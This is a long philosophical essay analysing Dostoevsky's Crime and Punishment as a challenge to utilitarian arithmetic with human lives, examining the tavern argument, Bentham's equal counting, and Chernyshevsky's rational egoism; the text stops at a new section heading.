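# Dostoevsky's Crime and Punishment as an objection to utilitarian arithmetic with human lives

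## What does a reader need to know about the novel and about utilitarianism?

Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* (1866) is a Russian novel about a poor former student who murders a pawnbroker after hearing someone argue that her money could do more good if it were given to other people. Critics and philosophers have read it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person's equally.

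### The story

Rodion Raskolnikov, twenty-three, has dropped out of his law studies in Saint Petersburg and cannot pay the rent on his garret. He pawns his few valuables with Alyona Ivanovna, an old woman who hoards money and shows her customers no mercy. Her meek half-sister Lizaveta lives with her and works for her. Raskolnikov has begun to think about killing the old woman and robbing her.

Marmeladov, a drunkard Raskolnikov meets in a tavern, tells him that his daughter Sonya has become a prostitute to feed the family. The next day Raskolnikov's mother writes that his sister Dunya has agreed to marry Luzhin, a well-off lawyer who may be able to help Raskolnikov too. Raskolnikov sees this as the same sacrifice Sonya made. "Never such a marriage while I am alive," he decides in Part I, chapter 4. He has also overheard a student in a tavern say it is "simple arithmetic" to kill the pawnbroker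 for the sake of the many people her money could help (Part I, chapter 6).

Raskolnikov goes to the pawnbroker's flat with an axe and kills her. Her half-sister Lizaveta walks in, and he kills her too. He escapes with a purse and a few pawned items, leaves most of the old woman's wealth behind, and hides what he took under a stone without counting it.

The killings come at the end of the first of the novel's six parts. Raskolnikov then falls ill and wanders the city, partly hiding his guilt and partly giving it away. Porfiry Petrovich, the investigator, suspects him after reading an article in which Raskolnikov claimed that a few extraordinary people have the right to step over the moral law. A house painter then falsely confesses to the murders. Raskolnikov tells the truth to Sonya, who was Lizaveta's friend, and she urges him to give himself up. Porfiry, by then certain of his guilt, later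 urges him to do the same. Dunya has meanwhile broken with Luzhin. Raskolnikov confesses to the police, a court sentences him to eight years of penal servitude in Siberia, and Sonya follows him there. For a long time he blames himself only for weakness. He begins to have a change of heart in the last pages of the epilogue.

### Publication and title

Dostoevsky wrote the book while in debt and trying to support the family of his brother Mikhail, who had died in 1864. In September 1865, after other appeals had failed, he offered a story to Mikhail Katkov, publisher of the monthly journal *The Russian Messenger*. The early drafts were in the first person, and one of them dealt only with the murderer's state of mind after the crime. That November Dostoevsky started again, turning the story into a full novel with a third-person narrator. He also worked in an older idea for a book about the Marmeladov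 family and drinking in Russia.

The journal ran the novel from January to December 1866, and a separate edition followed in 1867. The editors objected to the morality of one chapter, in which they saw traces of nihilism, the radical outlook of part of the younger generation. Dostoevsky thought they were mistaken but rewrote the chapter, which he said took as much work as writing three new chapters. Constance Garnett's English translation dates from 1914.

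The change of narrator affects how a reader encounters the argument about the pawnbroker. The narrator stays very close to Raskolnikov's mind, closer than was usual in fiction of the 1860s, so the reader learns most of the reasons for the killing as Raskolnikov considers them, and has to do much of the judging.

The Russian title is *Prestuplenie i nakazanie*, and English has no good equivalent for the first word. In *Guilt and Atonement*, a caption for a Cambridge University Library exhibition, Hall traces *prestuplenie* to *stupat'*, to step, and *prestupat'*, to step over or transgress. Crime as a stepping over is also the central image of Raskolnikov's article. The first German edition, in 1882, was titled *Raskolnikow*. Later ones used *Schuld und Sühne*, "Guilt and Atonement", which emphasises conscience. In 1921 Alexander Eliasberg chose *Verbrechen und Strafe*, and Hall points out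 that the German prefix *ver-* and the Russian *pre-* share a root.

### Utilitarianism in Bentham and Mill

Utilitarianism took its classic form in England. Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and others had already proposed parts of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* credits Bentham, a jurist and political reformer, with making it secular and systematic. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham set out a "principle of utility" by which one approves or disapproves of any action according to its tendency to increase or diminish happiness. He meant it to cover both private acts and government measures, and he thought it obvious how to apply it to a whole community. To him, a community is a "fictitious body" made up of its members, and its interest is only "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it".

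In symbols, let *w*₁(*a*) be the well-being that the first person will have if someone does act *a*, *w*₂(*a*) the second person's, and so on through all *n* people affected. The total is

*W*(*a*) = *w*₁(*a*) + *w*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ(*a*),

and the right act is whichever of the available acts has the highest *W*. It isn't enough for an act to do more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the classic view by comparison with every alternative open to the agent at the time, so an act that raises the total by 10 is wrong if the same person could have raised it by 15 some other way.

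Utilitarianism judges a measure by its effect on total well-being, not by how many people gain, so the common summary "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is misleading. Suppose a measure makes nine people better off by 1 unit each and one person worse off by 20. Nine out of ten gain, but the total falls by 11, so a utilitarian has to oppose the measure. If the one person loses only 5, the total rises by 4, and a utilitarian has to support the measure unless there is a better option, however the person who loses feels about the result.

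Nobody knows all of these figures in advance, so many utilitarians tell people to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. *Types of Utilitarianism*, by Chappell and colleagues, compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option saves 100 lives in expectation (0.1 × 1,000) and the second saves 75 (0.5 × 150), so on this view one should choose the first.

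John Stuart Mill, whose father was a follower of Bentham, published *Utilitarianism*, the best-known statement of the theory, in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1861 and as a book in 1863, shortly before Dostoevsky began his novel. Mill complained that opponents of the theory seldom acknowledge that its standard is the happiness of everyone concerned, not the agent's own. He required agents to be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" between their own happiness and other people's. He admired people who give up their own happiness for others, but he thought a sacrifice wasted if it did not increase, or tend to increase, total happiness.

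Utilitarians have disagreed about what well-being is. Bentham took it to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Mill agreed, but ranked some kinds of pleasure above others in quality. Some later utilitarians have instead counted the satisfaction of desires. The choice makes little difference to the pawnbroker's case, since destitution and violent death are normally bad on all of these accounts.

### Everybody to count for one

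In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill credits Bentham with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". It means that equal amounts of happiness have equal weight, no matter who feels them. If Alyona Ivanovna and Raskolnikov have equally bad toothaches, curing hers is worth as much as curing his.

The wording may be Mill's own. According to Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, the only similar phrasing in Bentham occurs in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which the young Mill edited. Ben-David, in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum*, could not confirm the exact sentence in Bentham either. Still, the idea is plainly Bentham's. In a French manuscript from the start of the French Revolution, which Guidi quotes, Bentham imagined a benevolent superior being with no favourites among a group of people. Such a being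 would take pleasure in any gain in happiness in proportion to its size, no matter whose it was. Since nobody can measure how much happiness different people are capable of, Bentham adopted the working assumption that they are all capable of the same amount.

According to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009), an article in *Utilitas*, the dictum that each person counts for one is usually taken only as a reminder to include everyone's interests in the calculation. It does not protect those interests, because a large enough gain elsewhere can override them. A person can be counted equally and still lose out, just as a voter can cast a valid ballot and still lose the election.

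The dictum also doesn't require anyone to treat all people alike from day to day. In a passage Ben-David quotes, Henry Sidgwick, the third of the classic utilitarians, explained that it only makes the goal precise, by fixing how much each person's happiness counts toward the general happiness. It doesn't determine how best to reach that goal. Parents who look after their own children first may well be bringing about the most happiness overall.

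Herbert Spencer, a philosopher of the same period, objected that utilitarians tacitly assumed an equal right to happiness. Mill answered in a footnote that if they assume anything, it is that "the truths of arithmetic are applicable to the valuation of happiness". This is a very exact statement of what a reader of *Crime and Punishment* has to accept or reject.

### Consequentialism, aggregation and deontology

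Utilitarianism combines several claims, and a person can reject one of them while keeping others.

Consequentialism is the wider family of views on which only the value of outcomes makes acts right or wrong. A consequentialist thinks breaking a promise is wrong when it makes things go worse, never merely because one promised. Consequentialists need not agree that happiness is what makes an outcome good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* mentions people who want as much freedom in the world as possible, or the survival of the species, and they are consequentialists as much as Bentham is.

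Aggregation means adding gains and losses across different people into one total. Someone who aggregates holds that improving five lives by a certain amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. Chappell and colleagues also accept a much harder consequence, that preventing some number of mild headaches, perhaps an enormous number, would be worth more than saving a person's life. They add that most people already live with trade-offs of this kind. Very low speed limits would save lives, but hardly anyone wants them, which means weighing drivers' convenience, summed over millions of journeys, against deaths.

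A consequentialist can refuse to add up goods across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of consequentialism that add up the goods within each person's life but not between lives, and others that rank whole outcomes without adding up their parts.

Deontology is the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. A deontologist may hold that one must not kill an innocent bystander even to prevent two other murders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists the categorical prohibition of such killings among the strengths of the approach. Deontologists can accept the arithmetic that makes two murders worse than one and still deny that it permits anyone to kill.

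### The question

Most readers finish the novel sure that Raskolnikov did wrong. Utilitarians can be sure of it too, so we learn little about their theory from the verdict alone. Whether the novel counts against utilitarianism depends on why the murder was wrong. Perhaps no total, however large, could have justified it, either because one person's life and other people's benefits should not be added together or because killing the pawnbroker was forbidden whatever the sum. In that case utilitarianism is false. But perhaps the method was sound and Raskolnikov used wrong figures or left things out. Then a utilitarian can condemn the murder as firmly as anyone without giving up any part of the theory.

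## What exactly is the argument for killing the pawnbroker?

The student's argument for killing Alyona Ivanovna and spending her money on others (the "tavern argument") takes up about a page of the novel. Raskolnikov hears it about six weeks before the murder. He has just pawned a ring, his sister's parting present, and has taken a violent dislike to the old woman at first sight. On the way home he stops at a cheap tavern, where the student is talking to a young officer at the next table. Raskolnikov already has an idea of his own "pecking at his brain like a chicken in the egg" (Part I, chapter 6).

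### What the student and the officer say

The student begins with gossip. In Garnett's translation, as Project Gutenberg prints it, he tells the officer that the pawnbroker lends a quarter of what an article is worth, charges five or even seven percent a month, and keeps the article if the borrower is a day late. Seven percent a month is 84 percent a year without compounding. Someone who pawns a coat worth four roubles gets one rouble, and is three roubles worse off if he comes back a day late. The pawnbroker also beats Lizaveta and takes everything she earns. Her will leaves Lizaveta only the furniture and other movables, and all the money goes to a monastery to pay for perpetual prayers for the old woman's soul.

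The student says he could kill the pawnbroker and take the money "without the faintest conscience-prick". At this stage he is only talking about robbery, and the officer laughs. The student then says he was joking, but has a serious question.

He puts "a stupid, senseless, worthless, spiteful, ailing, horrid old woman" on one side. She is "not simply useless but doing actual mischief", she has no idea what she is living for, and she will die "in a day or two in any case". He treats these complaints as one, although her temper, her effect on other people, her lack of purpose and her short future are different matters.

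On the other side are thousands of "fresh young lives thrown away for want of help". The pawnbroker's money, destined to be "buried in a monastery", could save dozens of families from destitution, vice and the Lock hospitals, which treated venereal disease. The student's figures are imprecise. In Garnett's translation he promises "a hundred thousand good deeds", but *Motivations to Murder*, an essay by the political scientist Lee Trepanier in VoegelinView, quotes a translation that has "a hundred, even a thousand". He says the money could help hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, then settles on "One death, and a hundred lives in exchange". The killer would use the money to devote himself "to the service of humanity and the good of all".

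The student adds only after this, with a "Besides", that her life has no value anyway. He says it is worth no more than the life of a louse or a black-beetle, and "less in fact because the old woman is doing harm". As evidence, he says she recently bit Lizaveta's finger so badly that Lizaveta almost lost it.

The officer agrees that the pawnbroker doesn't deserve to live, "but there it is, it's nature". He probably means that many undeserving people exist and it is nobody's job to remove them. The student answers that "we have to correct and direct nature", and that without this there would never have been a great man. For him it makes no moral difference whether an outcome happens by itself or somebody causes it. He says he has nothing against duty and conscience, "but the point is, what do we mean by them?" A utilitarian would answer that duty means doing the most good, but the student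 doesn't give an answer. He says he has another question, and the officer interrupts to ask whether he would kill the old woman himself.

The student answers "Of course not!", though a minute earlier he claimed he could kill her without a qualm. He says he was only arguing the justice of it, and that it has nothing to do with him. The officer replies that "if you would not do it yourself, there's no justice about it", and proposes another game.

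The officer's reply is logically weak. Many people could not bring themselves to amputate a leg but still think surgeons are right to do it. The student may refuse out of fear or squeamishness, and neither would make any of his premises false. But a utilitarian cannot say "nothing to do with me," because under utilitarianism each person must do the best act open to him. The student knows the woman's address and has just explained what her money could do, so either he is failing to do what his own argument requires or he doesn't quite believe it.

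Raskolnikov is shaken because he was beginning to have "the very same ideas" himself, although the narrator calls them ordinary youthful talk. The day before the murder he still takes the student's position, granting that his reasoning is "true as arithmetic" but insisting that he could never do it (Part I, chapter 5).

### The premises

The student is speaking in a tavern and leaves several steps out. With those steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

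1. *Factual.* Alyona Ivanovna harms the people around her and does not have long to live.
2. *Factual.* If nobody interferes, her money will go to a monastery and do no good there.
3. *Factual.* The same money could rescue a hundred or more young people from poverty, vice and disease.
4. *Factual, unstated.* A person who killed her would get the money, would spend it in this way, and could not do as much good by any other means.
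5. *Moral.* Gains to some people can make up for losses to others, so one can add them all into a single total.
6. *Partly factual, partly moral.* In that total, the rescue of the hundred outweighs the death of the one.
7. *Moral.* The act with the best total is right, even when it is the killing of someone who has not consented.
8. *Conclusion.* It is right to kill her and spend her money on the hundred.

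Premise 2 is not purely factual. The student assumes that the prayers the pawnbroker is paying for are worth nothing, but anyone who shares her faith may deny that the money is wasted.

He skips the comparison in premise 4. Classic utilitarianism requires him to compare killing her with every alternative, but he compares it only with leaving her alone.

Premise 5 is aggregation, and premise 7 is consequentialism applied to a killing. A deontologist can accept the first six premises and reject the seventh.

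Premise 6 compares one death with a hundred improved lives, though it sounds like plain counting because the student uses the word "lives" on both sides. The pawnbroker would lose her life, while most of the hundred would survive without her money, but in misery. If the hundred benefit equally, the total still favours the killing as long as each gains more than a hundredth of what she loses. But somebody has to estimate the sizes of the gains and losses, which can't be done just by counting people.

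The student's wording also departs from premise 7 in one respect. He asks, "would not one tiny crime be wiped out by thousands of good deeds?" A utilitarian who accepted his figures would not talk like that. If killing her had the best total of any available act, it would be the right act, and there would be no crime for the good deeds to wipe out. The student instead treats the killing as a wrong that remains until enough good deeds cancel it. Both views support killing the pawnbroker if his facts are correct, but they disagree in other cases.

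### Trading lives and ranking them

These eight steps don't include the student's comparison of the old woman to a louse, because the conclusion doesn't need it. The student does two things with her life, so quickly that they are easy to confuse. He *trades* it by setting her death against benefits to many other people, and he *ranks* it by giving it hardly any value in the first place.

We can see that neither depends on the other if we count an ordinary life as 1 and accept the student's claim that each person rescued is a life gained.

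| Value given to her life | People rescued | Balance in favour of killing her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |

In the top row she counts as much as anybody else, and the hundred outweigh her by 99. This result doesn't depend on contempt for her. In the third row she counts for about as much as an insect, so a single beneficiary is enough to outweigh her. The bottom row follows from reading literally the student's remark that her life is worth *less* than a louse's. If its value is below zero, killing her is an improvement even if the murderer throws the money away.

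Lizaveta provides another test. The student has just been telling the officer how gentle and willing she is and how sweet her smile is. Suppose that she owned the fortune and meant to leave it to the monastery, that she had thirty good years ahead of her, and that the money would give a hundred people one extra good year each. The trade would still favour killing her, by 100 years to 30. The ranking would give no reason to kill her, since no one in the tavern thinks she is a louse.

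So the insults to the old woman add nothing to the hundred-for-one calculation, though they may do a good deal to persuade the listener. People accept the killing of a spiteful usurer much more easily than the killing of her sister.

### What Bentham's equal counting allows

The dictum that everybody counts for one allows the trade, and utilitarianism requires it if the facts are as the student describes them. Whether the dictum rules out the ranking depends on what "worth no more than a louse" means. A slightly fuller formula separates its possible meanings.

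Let ℓ be the well-being the pawnbroker would have had in the rest of her life, and *k* the weight that someone gives to it. Let *n* be the number of people the money helps, *g* the average gain to each, and *h* the harm to others that her death would prevent. If we count only the effects that the student mentions, killing her is better than leaving her alone when

*n* × *g* + *h* > *k* × ℓ.

Equal counting fixes *k* at 1 for everyone, so it forbids setting it at 0.01 for the pawnbroker.

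It still allows a low figure for ℓ, though. If she is going to die in a day or two, she has only a day or two to lose, and a utilitarian will count her death as a much smaller loss than the death of a healthy twenty-year-old. It also allows a high figure for *h*, because the interest she charges and the beatings she gives her sister are real harms, and ending them is a gain.

When the student asks what the pawnbroker's life is worth, he calls her "sickly, stupid, ill-natured." Her sickness may lower ℓ, and her ill nature raises *h*. Her stupidity has no obvious place in Bentham's sum, although a follower of Mill might argue that a dull person has fewer of the higher pleasures.

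He also treats the harm she does as a reason to give her own welfare less weight. When she bites Lizaveta's finger, a utilitarian counts Lizaveta's pain and injury, and they are a reason to stop the biting. The old woman's own pain still matters as much as before, and anyone who gives it less weight because she bites, after already counting the harm to Lizaveta, counts the same bite twice.

Trepanier writes that in this speech the student "spells out utilitarianism". The passage he quotes ends at the arithmetic, one sentence before the student compares the pawnbroker's life to a louse's. Up to that point the description is mostly fair, apart from the student's idea that good deeds can make up for a crime. The comparison to a louse goes against the equal counting that Bentham and Mill insisted on, so a critic of utilitarianism can't use the student's contempt as evidence against the theory.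 But this helps a defender of the theory less than one might hope, because even with *k* at 1, the sum can still favour killing the pawnbroker if she has little time left and many people would benefit.

### The letter to Katkov

Dostoevsky had described the crime differently when he offered the story to Katkov from Wiesbaden in September 1865. In the letter, which Patheos' *Dostoyevsky Pitches “Crime and Punishment”* quotes at length in English, a poor student expelled from the university gives in to "certain strange, 'incomplete' ideas that are floating in the air". He decides to kill an old moneylender who is stupid, deaf, sick and greedy. The questions that unsettle him are all about her worth. He asks what she lives for and "Is she of any use to anyone at all?" In the translation Panichas quotes in *Schism*, she also charges scandalous interest and "devours the well-being of others".

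This version has the full ranking but not the hundred beneficiaries. The student wants to make his mother happy, rescue his sister from the advances of the man in whose house she works, finish his own studies and go abroad. He puts mankind last, planning to be honest for the rest of his life and carry out his "humanitarian duties" once he has what he needs. He expects this to "expiate his crime", if killing such a woman is a crime at all.

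With so few people benefiting, the result can depend on how much the student values the old woman's life. Suppose she has two good years left and the money is worth half a good year to each of the three family members. They gain 1.5 years and she loses 2, so the killing fails the test. If he counts her years at half their value, her loss shrinks to 1 and the killing passes. With a hundred beneficiaries, the gain is 50 years, and the killing passes whether or not he discounts her years. The student in the letter can try to make up the difference with his future services to mankind, but he has only promised these to himself.

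Raskolnikov is also far from impartial, as Mill required a utilitarian to be. A utilitarian with a stolen fortune would have to look for the people who could gain most from it, and they are unlikely to be his mother, his sister and himself.

In the finished novel, Dostoevsky divided this material between two people. Raskolnikov keeps the motive of helping his mother and sister, while the argument that the killing would benefit humanity goes to a stranger who has no family in the story and expects nothing from the old woman's death. I think this division matters for the philosophy as well as the plot, because it presents the argument without self-interest, in a form that a utilitarian has to answer. It also leaves open how much of the argument Raskolnikov ever adopted as his own.

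### Two later versions

In Part III, chapter 6, after a man in the street has called him a murderer to his face, Raskolnikov lies on his sofa and goes back over his reasoning for the murder. He gives himself reasons for thinking that he is a louse too. One is that he tried to be fair, "weighing, measuring and calculating", and so "Of all the lice I picked out the most useless one". He laughs, with reason, at his plan to take "only as much as I needed for the first step", which would have let the rest go to the monastery after all.

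The student wanted her dead so that the monastery would not get the money. A murderer who takes what he needs for himself and leaves the rest to the monks has given up premises 2 and 3, along with the benefit to the hundred young people. Only the ranking remains, and Raskolnikov now uses it to choose a victim. In the tavern it was an extra reason for thinking her death no great loss. He also returns to the family from the letter, sneering at the socialists' phrase "the happiness of all" and saying that he couldn't walk past his starving mother with a rouble in his pocket while he waited for it. Then he applies the ranking to himself and finds that he is perhaps "viler and more loathsome than the louse I killed".

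The last summary comes from Svidrigailov, a landowner who once employed Dunya and pursued her. He has listened through a door to Raskolnikov's confession to Sonya, and in Part VI, chapter 5, he explains the crime to Dunya. His version leaves out the old woman and says that "a single misdeed is permissible if the principal aim is right". He weighs a solitary wrongdoing against "hundreds of good deeds". He treats the extraordinary man theory from Raskolnikov's article as a separate "special little theory". He also mentions hunger, vanity, and the galling thought that "a paltry three thousand" would have changed the young man's whole future.

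Svidrigailov's principle contains no ranking, and it isn't really utilitarian. It requires a good aim, while a utilitarian judges an act by its actual or expected results. It also doesn't require the crime to bring about the good, whereas in the tavern the murder was supposed to pay for the good deeds. Svidrigailov requires only one misdeed and a great many good deeds, and he says he holds this theory himself.

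His conduct in the same chapter fits it. He has just set aside money for three orphaned children and donated to the institution that will care for them. He then lures Dunya to his rooms, locks the door, offers to save her brother if she will have him, and points out that nobody is near enough to hear her. By the student's arithmetic, the good he does for the orphans might outweigh the harm to Dunya, but a utilitarian would tell him to help the orphans and let her go.

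## Whose ideas was Dostoevsky attacking, and did he describe them fairly?

In his letter to Katkov, Dostoevsky blamed the murder on "incomplete" ideas floating in the air. Many of them came from Nikolai Chernyshevsky (1828–1889), who edited the radical monthly *The Contemporary*. Chernyshevsky taught rational egoism, the doctrine that people always pursue their own interest and that this interest, rightly understood, agrees with the common good. He set out the doctrine in the essay "The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy" (1860) and the novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863; English translation by Michael Katz, 1989).

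Chernyshevsky wrote *What Is to Be Done?* in prison. The government had arrested him in July 1862 on charges that Katz and William Wagner, in their introduction to the novel, describe as largely fabricated. When *Crime and Punishment* appeared, he was a convict in Siberia and in no position to answer it. Dostoevsky had visited him shortly before the arrest, after a series of fires in Petersburg. Sitnikova (2024), in *Meetings on Konnogvardeysky Boulevard*, recounts that Dostoevsky begged him to restrain the young radicals he suspected of setting the fires.

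### Why calculation was supposed to make people kind

Chernyshevsky's essay starts from the claim that people act for their own sake even when they seem selfless. In his account, a man who spends weeks beside a sick friend gives up his time and freedom to satisfy his own feeling of friendship, and would be more uncomfortable if he stayed away. A widow's lament is about who will care for her now. Chernyshevsky doesn't mean to belittle these people, and he points out that diamond and coal are both carbon but nobody thinks they are worth the same.

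He then defines good as very durable utility. A sunny day in Petersburg is only a pleasure, while moving to a healthy climate is useful, because it is a lasting source of pleasures. When interests clash, he puts mankind's above a nation's, a nation's above a class's, and a large class's above a small one's. He thinks this ranking needs no more proof than the axiom that "the larger quantity is greater than the smaller quantity". The student in the tavern could have taken his "simple arithmetic" from this argument.

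Chernyshevsky argues that an egoist should care about the larger quantity because people who harm the whole end up harming themselves. In his examples, manufacturers who demand protective tariffs impoverish their own customers, and landowners who live off serfs are ruined in the end. He also attributes most cruelty to want, comparing it to a crowd locked in a stifling room with one window, where people may even kill for a place beside it. He expected nine tenths of what is bad in society to disappear quickly once everyone had enough to eat, and he thought agricultural science could already supply the food.

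The novel portrays such an egoist in Lopukhov, a medical student who tutors Vera Pavlovna's brother. Vera's mother, Marya Aleksevna, wants her to marry a rich man whom Vera dislikes. Lopukhov tells Vera that everyone acts for their own advantage. When she objects that this is cold, he says the theory "teaches man how to procure warmth", just as a cold match lights a fire. He then abandons his degree to marry her and get her out of the house. He insists that he has sacrificed nothing, since he is doing what he likes best, and he worries about how to rid her of the "pernicious feeling of gratitude". His friend Kirsanov's rule for living is "Be honorable, that is, calculate carefully" (quoted in Farrell 2023, *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped*).

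Calculation makes people kind because they see that their own welfare depends on everyone else's and because they can help others without posing as benefactors.

If sitting up with a sick friend counts as egoism, then every act does, and the doctrine's claim about motives rules out nothing. Its claim that self-interest agrees with the common good can be tested, and it looks false in many cases. For example, a manufacturer can grow rich from a protective tariff and die before his country's resulting poverty affects him.

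### Pisarev's Bazarov

Dmitry Pisarev was twenty-one when he published the essay "Bazarov" in another radical journal, *The Russian Word*, in 1862. Bazarov, the hero of Ivan Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons*, is a young doctor who calls himself a nihilist and takes no principle on authority. Chernyshevsky thought the character slandered radical youth, but Pisarev welcomed him as their representative. The encyclopedia entry *Pisarev, Dmitry Ivanovich* quotes a passage in which Pisarev writes that only caprice or calculation governs Bazarov, who recognises no regulator "over him, nor outside him, nor inside him".

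Pisarev wrote that only personal taste keeps men like Bazarov from murder and robbery, and that the same taste leads them to make scientific discoveries. He added that clever people are honest because every crime, from lying to murder, is dangerous and therefore inconvenient. Chernyshevsky's egoist still has the welfare of mankind as his standard, even if he reaches it through his own pleasure, whereas Pisarev's Bazarov has no standard beyond himself. If a murder were safe, calculation would give Bazarov no reason against it.

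The two journals were soon quarrelling. Galounis (2020), in *On the Sources of Nihilism in Dostoevsky's "Crime and Punishment"*, describes how Pisarev's circle gave up Chernyshevsky's faith in the peasantry and made the freedom of the thinking individual an end in itself. Varfolomei Zaitsev, a member of the circle, held that the intelligentsia should act on the people's behalf without loving them. Dostoevsky called the quarrel a schism among the nihilists, and the Russian word for schism, *raskol*, is the root of Raskolnikov's name. Galounis follows the biographer Joseph Frank in arguing that Raskolnikov's utilitarian motive comes from Chernyshevsky and that his wish to be a Napoleon comes from Pisarev.

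That division is a little too simple, since Chernyshevsky also created a superman. Rakhmetov, the revolutionary in *What Is to Be Done?*, spends a night lying on nails to find out whether he can bear it. Sitnikova points out that Rakhmetov calls this a *proba*, a trial, and that Dostoevsky uses the same word when Raskolnikov visits the pawnbroker to try out his plan (Part I, chapter 1).

### Twice two makes four

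Dostoevsky's first full answer to Chernyshevsky was *Notes from Underground* (1864), the monologue of a spiteful recluse in Petersburg. In Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?*, Vera asks Lopukhov whether it is just a whim which hand she uses to turn a page of music. He answers that she uses whichever hand is more convenient, and that if she deliberately uses the other, some earlier cause put the idea into her head.

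The Underground Man's whole case is that every list of human advantages leaves out the one people value most, which is having their own way, even on a whim. He imagines a future in which science has tabulated all human actions like logarithms and everyone is prosperous, and he says people would wreck it merely to live by their own stupid will. He accepts the arithmetic and calls twice two makes four an excellent thing, but he adds that "twice two makes five is sometimes a very charming thing too" (*Notes from Underground*, Part I, chapter 9, Garnett's translation).

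Chernyshevsky could easily answer part of this by saying that a man who hurts himself to prove he is free wanted the proof more than comfort, so he still did what pleased him most. But if people can want their own way more than food and peace, then abundance may not make them cooperative, as Chernyshevsky predicted it would. Hannon, in *An Analysis of Freedom and Rational Egoism in Notes From Underground*, finds that Dostoevsky gives no reason to prefer his view of human nature to Chernyshevsky's. That seems too harsh. The Underground Man's examples are extreme, but spite and pride are common enough to trouble anyone planning a society around rational advantage.

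The attack is much weaker against utilitarianism. It concerns what people will choose, while utilitarianism is a theory about what they ought to do. A utilitarian can agree that people hate being managed and count that as one reason not to manage them.

### Luzhin's whole coat

In *Crime and Punishment*, Dostoevsky has Luzhin, Dunya's fiancé, argue for self-interest when he visits Raskolnikov's garret a few days after the murders (Part II, chapter 5). Luzhin says that when people obeyed the command to love their neighbour, they tore their coats in half to share them and everyone went half naked. But "Science now tells us, love yourself before all men", he says. He argues that if each person looks after his own coat, society will have more whole coats, so he is helping everybody by getting rich for himself.

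The conversation turns to the murder and to crime among educated people, and Luzhin deplores the state of morals. Raskolnikov asks him why he is worried, and says that if Luzhin's theory is carried out logically, "it follows that people may be killed". Luzhin protests that economic ideas are not an incitement to murder.

As an objection to egoism the retort is sound. Suppose a murder would bring the killer a benefit *G*, that he has a chance *p* of being caught, and that the punishment would cost him *C*. If he consults only his own interest, he should kill whenever

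*G* > *p* × *C*.

This calculation leaves out the victim's loss. The case against the murder shrinks towards nothing as *p* falls towards zero. Chernyshevsky would have to reply that murder always harms the murderer more than it benefits him, perhaps because a society in which people kill for money is worse for everyone in it. That is often true, but his reply works only if it is true in every case.

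Raskolnikov's retort does not apply to a utilitarian at all, because a utilitarian counts the victim's loss whether or not anyone catches the killer. It does not apply to the student in the tavern either, since he expects no gain for himself. Chernyshevsky had claimed that self-interest and the arithmetic of the common good lead to the same acts. Dostoevsky separated them, giving the self-interest to Luzhin and the arithmetic to the student, and each looks uglier alone. This is a fair way to ask what happens to the doctrine if self-interest and the common good lead to different acts.

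Luzhin is a very inaccurate portrait of Chernyshevsky, though. Chernyshevsky wrote that the wealth of individuals does society "far more harm than good", and he wanted cooperatives to replace competition. Luzhin also prefers a poor bride because it is "better for a wife to look upon her husband as her benefactor" (Part I, chapter 3), which is exactly the relation Lopukhov dreads.

Chernyshevsky had foreseen that readers might confuse his idea of advantage with ordinary greed. In his novel, the grasping Marya Aleksevna listens at the door while Lopukhov explains advantage to her daughter, and is delighted, thinking that he agrees with her. The narrator remarks that high-minded writers make the same mistake about people like Lopukhov. If she had asked him what he meant by the word, she would have realised that "the advantage of his advantage" was not the same as hers. Dostoevsky's Luzhin, a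 lawyer, understands advantage as Marya Aleksevna does.

Dostoevsky seems to have known this. Razumihin, Raskolnikov's friend, answers Luzhin's speech by complaining that "unscrupulous people have got hold of the progressive cause" and twisted it to suit themselves. His complaint accuses Luzhin but leaves open what the cause was like before Luzhin got hold of it.

### Lebezyatnikov

Luzhin lodges with his former ward Andrei Lebezyatnikov, a clerk who recites *What Is to Be Done?* almost word for word. Marmeladov is the first to mention him, recalling that Lebezyatnikov told him compassion is "forbidden nowadays by science itself" (Part I, chapter 2). Lebezyatnikov plans to join a commune, objects to kissing women's hands, and ranks cleaning cesspools above the work of Raphael and Pushkin because it is more useful. The narrator puts him among half-educated people who "caricature every cause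 they serve, however sincerely" (Part V, chapter 1).

Then Luzhin slips a hundred-rouble note into Sonya's pocket and publicly accuses her of stealing it. Lebezyatnikov had seen him plant the note and taken it for a secret act of charity, which pleased him even though he opposes private charity on principle. When he understands what Luzhin is doing, he denounces him in front of everyone and offers to swear to it before the police (Part V, chapter 3). He gains nothing by this and makes an enemy of Luzhin, his former guardian.

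Lebezyatnikov behaves much better than his slogans would suggest, and rather like one of Chernyshevsky's heroes. Lopukhov would say that Lebezyatnikov did as he liked. A critic of rational egoism would say that he was already decent and the theory had nothing to do with it. The scene fits both readings, but it doesn't fit the idea that believing in utility makes people wicked. Sitnikova thinks Dostoevsky's attitude to Lebezyatnikov was more complicated than it first appears. She also observes that vulgarising an idea does not refute it, and thinks this is why Dostoevsky needed a far more serious character to test Chernyshevsky's ideas.

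### The mandarin

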